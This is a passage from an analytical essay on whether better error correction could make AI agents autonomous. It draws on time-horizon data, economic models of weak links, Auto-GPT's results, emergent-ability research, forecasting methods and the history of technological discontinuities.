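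He also has a theoretical reason to expect steady doubling. When a task is twice as long, a model in training gets feedback half as often, so learning it should take about twice the computing power. If computing power grows exponentially, horizons should too. He doubts that any general skill removes the need for this extra computing power. A ten-million-year project might be much harder than ten separate million-year projects, because someone would have to combine ten extremely intricate pieces of work.

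Hilton does expect superexponential growth once AI substantially speeds up AI research. The AI Futures forecaster mostly agreed with him about the data and said the group's case rested on the argument about skills. So the existing measurements give little support to either side, and they disagree mainly about whether very long tasks require anything new.

### Evidence that would decide

Mathematics may provide an early test, because proofs are easier to check than most work. Hilton quotes the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who noticed that the time human experts needed for the problems AI could solve had grown about tenfold each year, from five seconds for grade-school problems to about 100 minutes for International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Based on that trend, Brown expected AI to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are among the most famous open questions in mathematics,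 in perhaps 2028, but he said it happened much sooner.

Hilton says that a careful study confirming this acceleration would be substantial evidence against his view. Researchers would have to count the problems that AI tried and failed to solve, because the solved ones may just have suited the system. They would also have to account for the computing power used in each attempt and decide which mathematicians to compare AI with. One commenter found no clear acceleration in an existing index of AI's mathematical ability, apart from a possible jump with GPT-6 Astra.

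For software, the most useful evidence would be results from successive models on the same set of much longer tasks, but METR has too few such tasks. Measuring horizons at 99% success would be even harder. The METR note estimates that it would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, with errors in far fewer than 1% of the tasks, because a few broken ones would make every agent look unreliable.

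Neither kind of evidence would show whether recovery was the cause. To find out, Zhao recommends running agents repeatedly on the same task at several lengths and deliberately adding errors. For example, an agent could move 50, 100, 200 or 400 of a shop's records, with a misread date planted near the start of half the runs. If it usually repaired the date and then did as well as in the clean runs, that would be direct evidence of recovery. If success in the clean runs still fell steeply with length, the cause would have to be mistakes unlike the planted one, or a problem other than error correction.

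## Which other abilities autonomy needs

The fourth premise is that models already have the other abilities that autonomous work requires. An agent that repaired every mistake it noticed could still fail a long task because it forgot what a customer asked for, worked on the wrong part of the job or ran out of ideas. The benefit of better correction depends on how an agent's abilities combine. Economists have studied a similar problem in factories and whole countries.

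### Two models of how abilities combine

*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) models work in which a mistake in any one of many tasks can ruin the product. The title refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because its O-rings malfunctioned. Kremer scores each worker by the share of the product's value expected to survive that worker's task, then multiplies the scores.

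Suppose an agent needs five abilities: correcting errors, remembering, judging what matters, having new ideas and keeping to a goal. If correction is at 0.1 and the other four are at 0.9, the product is 0.9⁴ × 0.1, or about 0.07. Raising correction to 0.9 increases the product to 0.59.

In the weakest-link model, output equals the lowest score. Jones (2007), in *The Weak Link Theory of Economic Development*, treats this as the extreme case of a family of models that differ in how much strengths make up for weaknesses. The family also includes the ordinary average, under which the agent with poor correction would still score 0.74.

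| Abilities | Product model | Weakest-link model |
|---|---|---|
| Correction at 0.1, the other four at 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.1 |
| All five at 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.9 |
| Correction and judgement at 0.1, the other three at 0.9 | 0.007 | 0.1 |
| Judgement at 0.1, the other four at 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.1 |

If correction is the only large gap, closing it makes the agent nine times better in both models. If judgement is just as poor, better correction moves the agent from the third row to the fourth. In the product model that is a ninefold gain, but the agent still fails 93% of the time. In the weakest-link model the agent does not improve. So the claim that better text correction could unlock autonomy depends on correction being the only large gap.

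Jones objects that Kremer's multiplication exaggerates the gains. If we take the fifth root of the product, the score is still zero when any one ability fails completely, but closing the gap raises it only from 0.58 to 0.9. We can't tell from the O-ring story alone which version is right for agents.

In the product model, improving one ability also has a larger effect when the others are strong. Raising correction from 0.5 to 0.9 adds about 3 percentage points to the product if the other four abilities stand at 0.5, and 26 points if they stand at 0.9. A fix that did little for an early AI model could therefore help a later one much more.

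Kremer assumes that quantity can't replace quality, so two mediocre chefs can't do the work of a good one. Majority voting on the Towers of Hanoi was an exception, but only because software could check whether two answers matched.

People can also do the work an agent is bad at, though the agent is then less autonomous. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb consider a worker who hands some tasks to a machine and spends the time saved on the rest. Demirer, Horton and Immorlica (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, add that the order of the steps matters. A firm may give AI a step that people do better, because this lets the AI work through a longer chain without stopping. If people have to step in throughout a job because the agent is poor at correction, improving that ability could join many short chains into one long one. This supports the claim, but it applies equally to any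 other ability an agent needs constantly, such as memory.

Jones doubts that poor countries usually lack just one thing. If a single fix worked, he argues, some government would have found it by trying different policies. He accepts that fixing the *last* bottleneck can have very large effects. AI developers have also tried many fixes, including several for correction, so by the same reasoning an easy fix that unlocked everything else would probably have been found quickly. The best counterargument is that the other gaps may have closed only recently.

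### Auto-GPT

An experiment in 2023 came close to testing whether a small capability step could unlock autonomous AI. Toran Bruce Richards, a software developer, released Auto-GPT on 30 March, according to Fortune (2023). He had wanted an agent to email him AI news every day. Fast Company reported that he found language models poor at long-term planning and unable to refine their approach in response to feedback. Auto-GPT put GPT-4 in a loop meant to help with both problems.

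*Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt*, a developer's post on OpenAI's forum, describes the program's instructions. GPT-4 received a goal and a list of 20 commands, including ones to search the web, save files, run code and start helper agents. It also received instructions to criticise its own behaviour constantly and reflect on past decisions. Every reply had to include its reasoning, a plan, some self-criticism and one command. The software ran the command, added the result to the prompt and sent it back to GPT-4 for the next reply.

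In the developer's example, a short story about flowers, GPT-4's self-criticism consisted of general advice, such as avoiding clichés and not generating too many ideas. It didn't identify any mistake in what the agent had already done. The developer doubted that the self-criticism was needed, but removing the reasoning caused problems.

The software also had faults. It apparently put each of GPT-4's replies into the next prompt twice, and it started helper agents without giving them the main agent's findings. The developer removed the helpers, which roughly halved the number of calls to the model, and thought the simpler version worked much better.

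In September 2023, the project's developers explained on GitHub, a code-sharing site, why they thought such agents fail. They listed misunderstanding the task, drifting away from it, running out of room for the record of earlier steps, and lacking suitable tools. They also listed poor self-correction, because agents often didn't notice that an action had failed and carried on as if it had worked. Even so, they thought that once an agent passed one of their tests 30% to 80% of the time, getting it above 95% was probably "a matter of minor prompt optimization", a view much like the third premise.

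Auto-GPT did poorly when researchers tested it. Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023), in *GAIA*, wrote 466 questions that are simple for people but take several steps, such as finding the number of patients enrolled in a particular clinical trial. People got 92% right and typically took between 6 and 17 minutes. GPT-4 got 15% when a person chose add-on tools for it. Auto-GPT, which let GPT-4 choose its own tools, gave what the researchers called disappointing results. *Eliza* (2025), a paper about a later agent, lists these scores:

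| System | Easiest questions | Middle level | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 9.7% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Auto-GPT | 15.1% | 0.6% | 0% |

The two papers differ on the easiest questions, where Mialon and colleagues thought Auto-GPT compared badly even with GPT-4 alone. In both papers, the loop didn't help with harder questions.

### Whether the software or the model was at fault

Mialon and colleagues, one of whom worked on AutoGPT, suspected that the fault lay in how the program called GPT-4, including its prompt and settings. They had seen GPT-4 backtrack and refine its searches when a person chose its tools, so the model could correct itself to some extent in better conditions. *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (2023) found that similar agents did well on narrower tasks, where they beat models trained to imitate good decisions. So the loop was useful for some tasks, but it didn't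 produce an agent that could handle work in general.

Others blamed the model. In one forum debate, a participant hoped that a better loop could draw general intelligence out of GPT-4. A sceptic replied that a generally intelligent model would have recognised the opportunity and made even a crude loop work, so if the first simple attempt failed, slightly better software would not help. The sceptic admitted that some trivial addition to the prompt might prove this wrong within a month.

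This argument is too strong. A capable person would also struggle if someone kept deleting their notes, and the syntax check in SWE-agent showed that ordinary software can help a model without changing it. But later results suggest that the model was the larger problem. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran newer models on 165 of the GAIA questions in two general-purpose scaffolds.

| Model | HAL Generalist Agent | Open Deep Research |
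|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 49.7% | 50.3% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 64.8% | 57.6% |

Auto-GPT's average had been about 5%. The scores are only roughly comparable, because the earlier ones may come from different questions and the newer models may have seen some of the public questions in training. Still, GPT-4.1 scored about the same in both scaffolds, while changing the model shifted scores by 7 to 15 points. The scaffold mattered more for Claude Opus 4, though a different reasoning setting may explain part of that gap.

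Answering short research questions is also much easier than doing a job. *TheAgentCompany* (2024) gave agents work in a simulated software company, where they had to browse internal websites, write code and message colleagues. The best agent finished 30% of the tasks, mostly simpler ones. Agents have since become much more capable, as the port of Bun shows.

Auto-GPT is therefore good evidence that telling a fluent model to criticise itself is not enough for autonomy. It is weaker evidence about whether better correction would be enough, because GPT-4 followed the instruction without getting any better at finding mistakes. The success of later agents cannot show which ability was missing either, because newer models improved at many things at once.

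### Learning during a task

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, thinks the main ability current models lack is learning as they work. Training sets a model's weights (its adjustable numbers), which normally stay fixed while the model is in use. This was true of both GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Gwern argues that an agent's errors compound, driving its success rate towards zero as tasks get longer. People don't seem to be limited in this way. Someone who can't finish a job in four hours may well finish it in 48. When people fail at a step, they try it again and soon get it right nearly every time, even if they last practised it days ago. Gwern doubts that a model could match this just by rereading the record of what it has done. If rereading were as good as training, developers would have no reason to fine-tune models on new data. The improvement from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 also came from training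 better networks rather than from prompting the old ones more cleverly. Gwern expects an agent that updated its weights during a task to lose accuracy more slowly as tasks got longer.

METR's data on people show a slower decline, but a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve without any learning. Agents with frozen weights have also done what Greenblatt judged to be months of useful work on easily checked software. They recorded their findings in code and tests, so frozen weights don't rule out long work of that kind. A better test of Gwern's view would be to give the same model the same long task with and without weight updates.

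Better correction would help an agent learn, but it wouldn't replace learning. Suppose an agent misreads 20 dates in every 100 records and repairs 90% of those mistakes. It leaves two wrong dates in every 100 records, no matter how many it has processed. A clerk would probably ask about the date format once and then rarely get it wrong. The agent could write the rule in its notes, which should work for a rule this simple but would work less well for a skill that is hard to put into words, such as telling which complaints are urgent.

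A related problem, according to another critic, is knowledge that isn't on the internet. Anyone who builds a company or a large program learns hundreds of connected facts about why things are the way they are. A model has to fit all of these facts into its context window (the text it can read at once), and the critic expects it to struggle more as the number of facts grows, regardless of the task's length.

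### Long-term memory

Some forum writers compare a language model to a genius with severe amnesia, who could answer hard questions but would be almost useless as an employee. One was surprised that agents could manage even 15-minute tasks without anything like human memory. Agents now complete much longer tasks, so saved files and larger context windows have substituted for memory better than that writer expected.

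Memory was an obvious limit in Auto-GPT, whose developers told GPT-4 in the prompt that it had room for only 4,000 words and should save anything important to a file. They noted that a memory system makes every run more expensive and may help only in long runs. More recently, Pai and Xian's model did far worse at computing MD5 when it lost access to its earlier reasoning.

Correction can't replace memory, because an agent can't check an invoice against an instruction it no longer has, but it can make memory more useful. The Gemma3 model that kept a running sum lasted longer when it could see only its most recent turns, since a full record of its mistakes led it to make more. An agent that keeps its full history without correcting the mistakes in it may therefore do worse than one that discards older turns.

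### Judgement and taste

Work also requires people to decide what is worth doing. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers have about 100 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but their users are not 100 million times more productive, partly because people still have to decide "what hypothesis to test". He expects weak links like this one to slow economic growth from AI until machines can take over the vast majority of them.

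Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) replies that Jones assumes a fixed set of tasks and probably underestimates how general AI's abilities will be. In Jones's fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% by 2040, whereas Bayesian Investor expects at least 30%. If AI improves at everything together, no single weak link will hold it back for long. That would make early autonomy more likely, but because of general progress rather than a small step in correction.

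Auto-GPT's flower story shows why judgement is hard to correct. GPT-4 had eight story ideas, each rated by one of its helpers, and wrote a program to pick the one with the highest rating. The winner, with a rating of five, was about a botanist who finds a rare orchid. Any competent check would confirm that five was the highest rating, but it wouldn't show whether the story deserved it.

The same problem appears in longer work. Greenblatt's agents chose poor priorities even when they had good tests. On Feng and colleagues' programming tasks, a human plan helped agents slightly more than test results did.

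Correction helps when a bad decision leads to a visible failure, but bad decisions often don't. A researcher who spends a year on a dull question may make no mistakes, and nothing in the finished work will show what the year could have produced. Better correction would therefore leave much of this ability unchanged.

### New ideas

Some sceptics think that language models recombine what they have learned but can't produce important new ideas. One sceptic argued in early 2025 that the models' general reasoning had hardly advanced since GPT-3.5, and that later models had improved only at mathematics and coding puzzles. GPT-5.4 Pro's proof about primitive sets, which surprised a specialist, is hard to reconcile with the strongest form of this view. But the proof shows only one kind of originality, in a field where people can check whether an idea works.

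Correction can pick out a good idea from many bad ones, but only if the model produces a good one. Suppose one in every 1,000 of a model's suggestions is excellent. If it makes 5,000 suggestions, the chance that at least one is excellent is over 99%, and a perfect checker would find it. If the checker approves every excellent suggestion but also 1% of the bad ones, it will pass about ten bad suggestions for each excellent one.

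The value of better correction depends on whether a model produces good ideas rarely or never. In mathematics and some programming, models seem to produce them occasionally, and checking is reliable enough to find them. In a field such as business strategy, a model may have plenty of good ideas, but testing one can take years.

### Keeping to a goal

Auto-GPT's developers wanted an agent to stick to its task and ask before changing or expanding it. Other writers call the missing ability executive function, the capacity to stay on task and organise one's thinking. Greenblatt's agents still needed reminders of their priorities in 2026.

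People disagree about whether training will produce a general form of this ability. One sceptic had expected reasoning models to learn a compact method for thinking productively for as long as a problem required. Instead, each version seemed to have a limit that took more training to extend, and the sceptic expected the same of agents. An opponent thought that training on many different long tasks would teach skills that carry over to new ones. Steadily growing time horizons fit both views, because either a general skill or a series of separate extensions could produce them.

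Of the other abilities autonomy might need, sticking to a goal is the one that better correction could come closest to supplying. If a person has written down the goal, a checker can compare each action with it. If an agent asked to move a shop's records starts redesigning the shop's website, the checker can flag the mistake. It can also reject a false claim that the work is finished. But the goal must be clear enough to check against. "Make the shop more successful" doesn't specify whether to redesign the website, so the agent would still need judgement to decide.

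### Whether these are all forms of correction

A defender of the claim could reply that most of these abilities are forms of correction. An agent has to notice that an attempt failed before it can learn from the failure, and see that a plan isn't working before it can revise it. Keeping notes up to date means finding the outdated ones, and an agent that has drifted from its goal has made an error that it could correct.

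There is a good deal of truth in this. Auto-GPT's developers defined self-correction as recognising that a task isn't going to plan and responding appropriately, which would cover much of what a good employee does. An agent that never noticed failure could hardly learn from it. Getting better at noticing failure might therefore raise several of the five scores at once, and the gain would be larger than the table suggests.

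But an agent that notices a mistake can't always fix it. An agent with a perfect alarm would know exactly which statement, decision or note was wrong, but not what should replace it. It could fix the misread date at once. But it would still have to think of a better research plan if the alarm marked its plan as a poor choice, and it would need a record of what the customer said in March if the alarm marked its guess as wrong. Anything the agent still couldn't do with such an alarm requires an ability other than noticing mistakes.

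Two experiments partly carry out this test. The maths model that Ye and colleagues pretrained on perfect solutions hardly improved when an imperfect detector flagged steps for it to retry. Test results helped agents far more on Feng and colleagues' tasks, but some agents kept making the same superficial change after the tests had failed several times.

The reply uses "error correction" most loosely when it applies the term to learning. Neural networks learn by adjusting their weights to reduce the error in their predictions, so all their learning is error correction in a mathematical sense. But a spam filter also corrects errors in that sense, so the term no longer identifies anything that present models lack. People also learn without making mistakes, for instance when a clerk gets faster at a job they have always done correctly.

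A broad definition also makes the third premise harder to defend. If "correction" means finding and fixing slips in text, a modest improvement may be achievable, but an agent would still need memory, judgement and sometimes new ideas. If it also covers replacing a bad plan with a good one and learning a trade on the job, an agent may need very little else, but nobody has shown that such an improvement would be small. The argument works only if "correction" means the same thing in both premises.

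## Why gradual gains can look sudden on benchmarks

If a modest improvement in correction could make AI systems much more autonomous, people would want advance warning, but test scores don't always provide it. As developers train larger models on more text, the models' average error in predicting the next token, called the loss, falls so smoothly that researchers can extrapolate it from small models to very large ones. Yet on some tests, scores stay near zero, or no better than guessing, as models grow, and then rise steeply.

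### The first catalogue of jumps

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects dozens of examples of emergent abilities, which it defines as abilities that larger models have and smaller models don't. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, when the score jumped. Scores for Google's LaMDA models didn't jump until 68 billion.

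Another test, Word in Context, asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing. Its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause, and proposed training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later beat chance without that redesign. A long run of failures therefore doesn't show that a design has reached its limit, so it doesn't by itself establish that language models need a major redesign, as sceptics such as LeCun say.

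The catalogue also included techniques that help only large models. Writing out intermediate steps improved answers to maths problems only once models reached around 100 billion parameters. In another experiment, researchers had models propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true. This was the better way to find out which questions a model could answer, but only at 52 billion parameters, the largest size they tried. So a form of self-checking that doesn't help one model may help a later one.

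### How a scoring rule can create a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns a point only if every token is right. The score is then the accuracy per token raised to the tenth power, the same formula as for the steps of a task.

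| Accuracy per token | Score, all or nothing | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 70% | 3% | 3 |
| 80% | 11% | 2 |
| 90% | 35% | 1 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.1 |

The last two columns describe the same models. The number of wrong tokens falls steadily from the start, while the all-or-nothing score hardly moves at first and then rises about 55 points in the last row.

A small test makes early progress even harder to see. The model in the first row gets about one answer in a thousand completely right, so on a test of 100 questions it would usually score zero. On a test of 10,000 questions it would get about ten right, enough for researchers to see that it had some ability.

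Longer answers delay the rise but don't make it much steeper. Whether an answer has 100 tokens or 10,000, the score climbs from about 2% to about 78% as the error rate per token halves four times. If each new model halved the error rate, the climb would take four models, and someone who tested only every fourth model would see a single jump.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four GPT-3 models, which had to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Under all-or-nothing scoring, the models seemed to acquire these abilities suddenly. The researchers then scored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be added, deleted or replaced to correct an answer, and the improvement looked smooth. When they generated more test questions, every model beat chance even under all-or-nothing scoring.

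"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests that supplied many of the original examples of sudden jumps in performance. Of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred scoring rules, at most five showed possible jumps. More than 92% of the jumps on a hand-made list came from just two rules, exact match and multiple choice, which both give a point or nothing. With about 220 tests, 40 scoring rules and 10 families of models, there were nearly 90,000 combinations in which a jump could appear by chance.

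"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also describes an experiment that deliberately produced sudden jumps in measured ability. The researchers trained small networks to reconstruct pictures, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the pictures with an error below a chosen cutoff, the larger networks seemed to gain the ability suddenly.

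This is strong evidence that a scoring rule can make a gradual gain look like a jump. It doesn't show that every jump arises this way, and Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly did not claim that it does. Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six BIG-Bench tests, models assigned more probability to the right answers well before their scores rose, but they noted that this neither explained the jumps nor predicted when they would occur.

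### Work that is all or nothing

Snell, Wallace and colleagues replied in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) that in many practical settings people care about an all-or-nothing result. If a model writes 2,213 when the right total is 9,213, it has made only one mistake by token edit distance, but the accounts are wrong by 7,000. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of this research, asks whether an ability that improves smoothly under a finer measure should still count as emergent.

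An all-or-nothing score probably suits a customer, because a shop that gets nothing from a half-finished data migration will experience gradual improvement as sudden. A forecaster should prefer a finer measure. How sudden the change is for the customer also depends on whether anyone can finish the work. Code that fails one test out of 50 may please a programmer, who could perhaps fix it in a few minutes, but it would be useless to someone who can't program.

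### Abilities that appear at a particular loss

Some tests show a threshold even under smooth scoring. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and gave them 12 tests. Models with the same loss got similar scores, whatever their size. On eight of the tests, scores improved steadily from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, which covered exam questions and maths word problems, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, roughly the point at which a model typically gives the right next token a probability of 11%.

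To check whether the scoring rule was responsible, they re-scored the two sets of exam questions by the probability a model gave the right option, which can change by any amount. The score still stayed flat until the loss fell to about 2.2. They also tried the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities for each option, so lower is better. It improved both before and after that threshold, but they noted that a better Brier score doesn't always mean better performance on the task.

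A model's Brier score, where lower is better, can improve even if the model gets no better at picking the right answer. On questions with four options, a model that picks one at random and gives it a 100% chance scores 1.5 on average, while a model that gives each option a 25% chance scores 0.75. This weakens one part of the case against emergence, because Schaeffer and colleagues had shown that LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tests disappeared when measured with the Brier score. Some of that smooth improvement could have come from models assigning less extreme probabilities to their guesses.

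Snell and colleagues also found that scores stayed flat and then rose on two multiple-choice tests that they scored by probability. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025), small models learned to recall sequences from earlier in their input. Larger models needed fewer training examples, but models of every size acquired a given ability at about the same loss. Two closely related abilities had different loss thresholds, about 0.1 and 0.065.

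In the experiments by Du and colleagues, scores began to rise at the threshold of 2.2 and then climbed gradually, so a model that had just crossed it had only the first traces of an ability. The figure of 2.2 applies only to their training text and their way of dividing it into tokens.

A stricter kind of threshold comes from a model's structure. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a network can't solve at a given difficulty unless it has a minimum number of layers. Changing the scoring rule doesn't remove that limit. But the limit matters less for current agents, because a model that writes out its working can do in text some of the steps that would otherwise require extra layers.

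### The same training with different luck

Developers usually train a large model only once, so a jump between two models may partly reflect luck. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) measured the role of luck by training 200 small networks at each of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then testing them on 40-digit numbers. Networks of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples.

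At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters, with some networks doing well and others failing. The likelihood of success rose fairly gradually with network size, but the most common result jumped from failure to success at a certain size.

Suppose successful networks score 95% and failed ones score 5%, and the chance of success at four increasing sizes is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. The average score rises evenly, from 23% to 41%, 59% and 77%. But someone who trains one network at each size might see scores of 5%, 5%, 95% and 95%, and may conclude that the third size crossed a threshold. With different random seeds, the jump could come earlier or later, or a larger network could score lower than a smaller one.

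The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous score, the loss on the worst token in each answer. So the split reflected whether each network had learned the skill, not how it was scored. No network below a certain size succeeded. Just above that size, a few did, but most still failed until the networks were considerably larger.

Training hundreds of large language models would cost too much, so researchers reset part of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, and trained it further on different mixtures of news articles and exam questions, repeating the process 80 times for each mixture. When exam questions made up 5% of the text, most copies of the half-billion-parameter version scored near zero. At 10%, the copies split into two groups, and above 20%, all of them did about as well as guessing or better. All copies of a version three times as large reached that level at 10%.

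The failed copies hadn't learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, so they scored below the 25% expected from guessing. Much of this jump came from learning to give a valid answer, and only a little from recovering knowledge. Grok Code Fast 1 had a similar problem with the patch format, which hid its ability to fix bugs. Both cases fit the idea that a small missing skill can conceal a larger one. But if one developer's model acquires such a skill and another's doesn't, the difference may come from the random seed rather than the improvement the developer credits.

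### Forecasting from rare successes

Forecasters can extrapolate from a very small success rate, but not from a score of zero. Suppose three models of increasing size solve a hard problem once in 100,000 attempts, once in 10,000 and once in 1,000. With one attempt each, all three would almost certainly fail and score zero. But the success rate grows tenfold with each model, and if the trend continued for two more, the last would succeed once in ten attempts. PassUntil, a method from 2024, measures success rates too low for an ordinary test to detect. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), forecasters can use these measurements from smaller models to predict a larger model's chance of solving an individual problem.

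OpenAI similarly predicted GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power. According to *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), OpenAI averaged the logarithm of the pass rate over many problems and extended the trend. OpenAI also noted that larger models sometimes did worse on individual problems, even while the average improved smoothly.

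When even repeated attempts fail, researchers can make the task easier. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned small models on examples of each task, which made scores start to rise in weaker models. More examples moved this point further, so they could work backwards to estimate where it would be with almost no examples. On four standard tests, their estimates came within 0.1 of the loss at which scores actually began to rise. At best, they could predict this point using models trained with a quarter of the computing power needed to reach it. This lead is useful but modest, since developers can increase computing power fourfold fairly quickly.

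### Forecasting with hints

The most impressive forecasts so far come from giving models part of the solution. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) showed models the first part of a worked solution, showed them the whole solution with some words hidden, or let a stronger model influence each token the weaker one wrote. Small models that scored near zero unaided began to get answers right, and their scores rose smoothly as the hints grew. With half the words of a solution visible, models scored above 7% with about a thousandth of the computing power needed to rise above near-zero scores unaided.

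Giving a model more help had much the same effect as making it larger, so the researchers could fit one curve to both size and help and use it to predict how a large model would score with no help. They tested this on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, using the method in which a stronger model influences each token. The large model actually scored 25.9%.

| Models used for the forecast | Method | Error in the forecast |
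|---|---|---|
| Up to 1/1,000 of the large model's computing power | With hints | under 3 points |
| Up to 1/1,000 | Without hints | 13 points |
| Up to 1/10 | Without hints | 12 points |

A forecast 13 points too low predicts only about half the large model's real score. Using much larger models without hints barely helped, so the choice of what to measure mattered more than how close the models were to the final size. Across several model families and three tests, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

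The method needs worked solutions, which many real jobs don't have. The large model in the table came from a single training run, so the forecast could have looked worse with another seed. The researchers tested the method on maths and exam questions. They suggest hints could help predict performance on long agent tasks, but they haven't tried it.

### When forecasts fail

Scores on many tests don't follow a simple curve as models improve. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) proposed a law that predicts a model's average score over many tests from its loss, but left predicting scores on individual tests for later work. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 of those tests and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the others, scores jumped, fell as models improved, moved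 up and down, or showed no clear trend.

The pattern could also change with small differences in the experiment. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test about everyday life, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another, which differed in the number of answer options, among other things. On another test, one study seemed to show no trend only because its models were too similar. Lourie and colleagues think better methods may solve some of these problems. Hints deal with scores near zero, but a forecaster still has to check that the score rises with model size.

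Another approach is to look inside a model for an early sign of the ability. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small networks that suddenly learned to copy repeated sequences. Part of each network first had to learn to look back at the previous token. The copying ability followed a median of 975 training steps later, about 15% of the training needed to reach it. The loss gave only about 50 steps' warning. In tests on ten new networks of a different width, the forecast range always included the actual time when copying emerged.

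But the sign was unreliable on its own. Howe also built an artificial language in which looking at the previous token was useful for another reason. The sign then gave a false alarm in all ten networks that he had prevented from learning to copy. The false alarms stopped when he also required early signs of copying in the network's output. This is a single-author preprint about very small networks. Nobody has found a comparable early sign for the ability to find mistakes in a long record, and counting how often a model writes "wait" could raise similar false alarms.

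### Watching for a jump in autonomy

Long tasks are especially likely to show sudden gains because an agent often gets no credit for unfinished work. As with long answers, halving the rate of unrepaired mistakes four times can raise the success rate from about 2% to about 78%. The last halving adds only about 17 points, so it should not be credited with unlocking the ability. The earlier halvings reduced the error rate by the same proportion, but fewer people would have noticed them.

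This makes part of the claim about text correction more plausible. Correction could improve gradually for years and then, over a few models, turn agents that rarely finish a certain kind of job into agents that usually do. People could also detect this progress before agents usually finish the jobs, by counting unrepaired mistakes per step or by running the same long task thousands of times to measure a success rate far below 1%. If neither measure were improving, a small further gain in correction would be unlikely to unlock much autonomy.

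Testing models with hints might give an earlier warning and show which ability was missing. In the programming tests by Feng and colleagues, agents did better with one kind of hint, a plan written by a human. Researchers could give successive models a plan, a list of the mistakes made so far, or the first three quarters of a finished project, and measure how much of each kind of help a model needs to complete the rest. If new models needed less and less help with mistakes but just as much help with plans, better correction would soon stop making them more autonomous.

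## Whether AI progress has come in jumps

A sudden gain in autonomy is more plausible if technologies often improve suddenly. The research group AI Impacts, which studies the likely course of AI, tried to find out how often this happens. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) searched the history of ships, bridges, explosives, chess programs and much else.

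The group measured each advance by how many years early it arrived. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. If a new machine reaches 800 units today, the gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only five, so the advance came 95 years early. The group called an advance a discontinuity if it came more than 10 years early, and a large one if it came more than 100 years early. It also judged whether each one was robust, meaning it clearly broke with a well-established trend.

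| | More than 10 years early | More than 100 years early |
|---|---|---|
| All discontinuities | 88 | 39 |
| Robust ones only | 20 | 14 |

These came from 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. Ten events produced the 14 large, robust discontinuities, because one event can break several records. Twelve of the trends, or 32%, had at least one of these discontinuities. That figure is probably too high for technology in general, since the researchers picked trends they thought likely to contain a jump. In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a forum writer counted big discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies and guessed that a third of them would hold up under closer study. That would leave 4 in 50, or 8%, which the writer thought might still be too high.

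### What caused the largest jumps

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes each of the ten events. In 1919, Alcock and Brown made the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, at about four times the speed of the fastest ocean liner. Planes had been getting faster for years, but none had been able to fly the roughly 1,600 miles. Once a plane could fly that far, the top speed for crossing the Atlantic jumped because it reflected all the earlier gains in speed.

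This event is the closest parallel of the ten to the claim about text correction. An agent's reliability would correspond to a plane's range, and its other skills to the plane's speed, which is useless for a crossing until the range is long enough. The record jumped only because planes were already fast, which shows how much the claim depends on the fourth premise.

Grace noticed the same pattern in the first intercontinental missiles. A missile has to travel very fast to coast most of the way across an ocean, so the first one to do it was bound to break the speed record by a wide margin. She thought someone who had followed the progress of rockets could have predicted this jump.

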